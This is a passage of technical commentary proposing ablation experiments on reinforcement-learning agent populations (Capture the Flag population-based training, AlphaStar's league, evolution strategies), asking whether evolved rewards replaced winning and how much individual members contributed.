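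The Capture the Flag population would be a better subject. Researchers could stop all copying and mutation late in training, let the members keep learning from their final reward tables, and track the win rate and the events in the tables. If the win rate fell while the members earned more private reward, selection had been keeping them from pursuing a different goal. If the win rate stayed level, the evolved tables had become a good substitute for winning. The published ablations compare fixed rewards with evolved ones but do not include this run, and the AlphaStar ablations do not include a league whose pool of opponents stops growing partway through. A laboratory may have run such checks without publishing them.

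The last experiment needs no new runs for ES. Removing any one of 30 copies leaves the expected update unchanged and raises its variance by about 3%. In PBT, the effect of removing a member depends on when it is removed. All the final members in Jaderberg's family trees descended from one starting model, so removing that model at the beginning would have given every survivor a different ancestor. Removing one of its many descendants near the end would change very little.

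When Vinyals and colleagues removed whole groups of exploiters from the league, the main agents were weaker, but this does not show how much any one exploiter contributed. An exact difference payoff would require a new 44-day run for each member removed. Testing Mahajan's five policies would take much less compute. Often only one of them solved a given puzzle, so removing one should lower coverage at once, as Williams would expect of a fleet herd. Researchers would then have to retrain the remaining four together. If one of them learned to solve the missing puzzles, that would show that the credit rule maintains the division of labour, which would not depend on any particular member.
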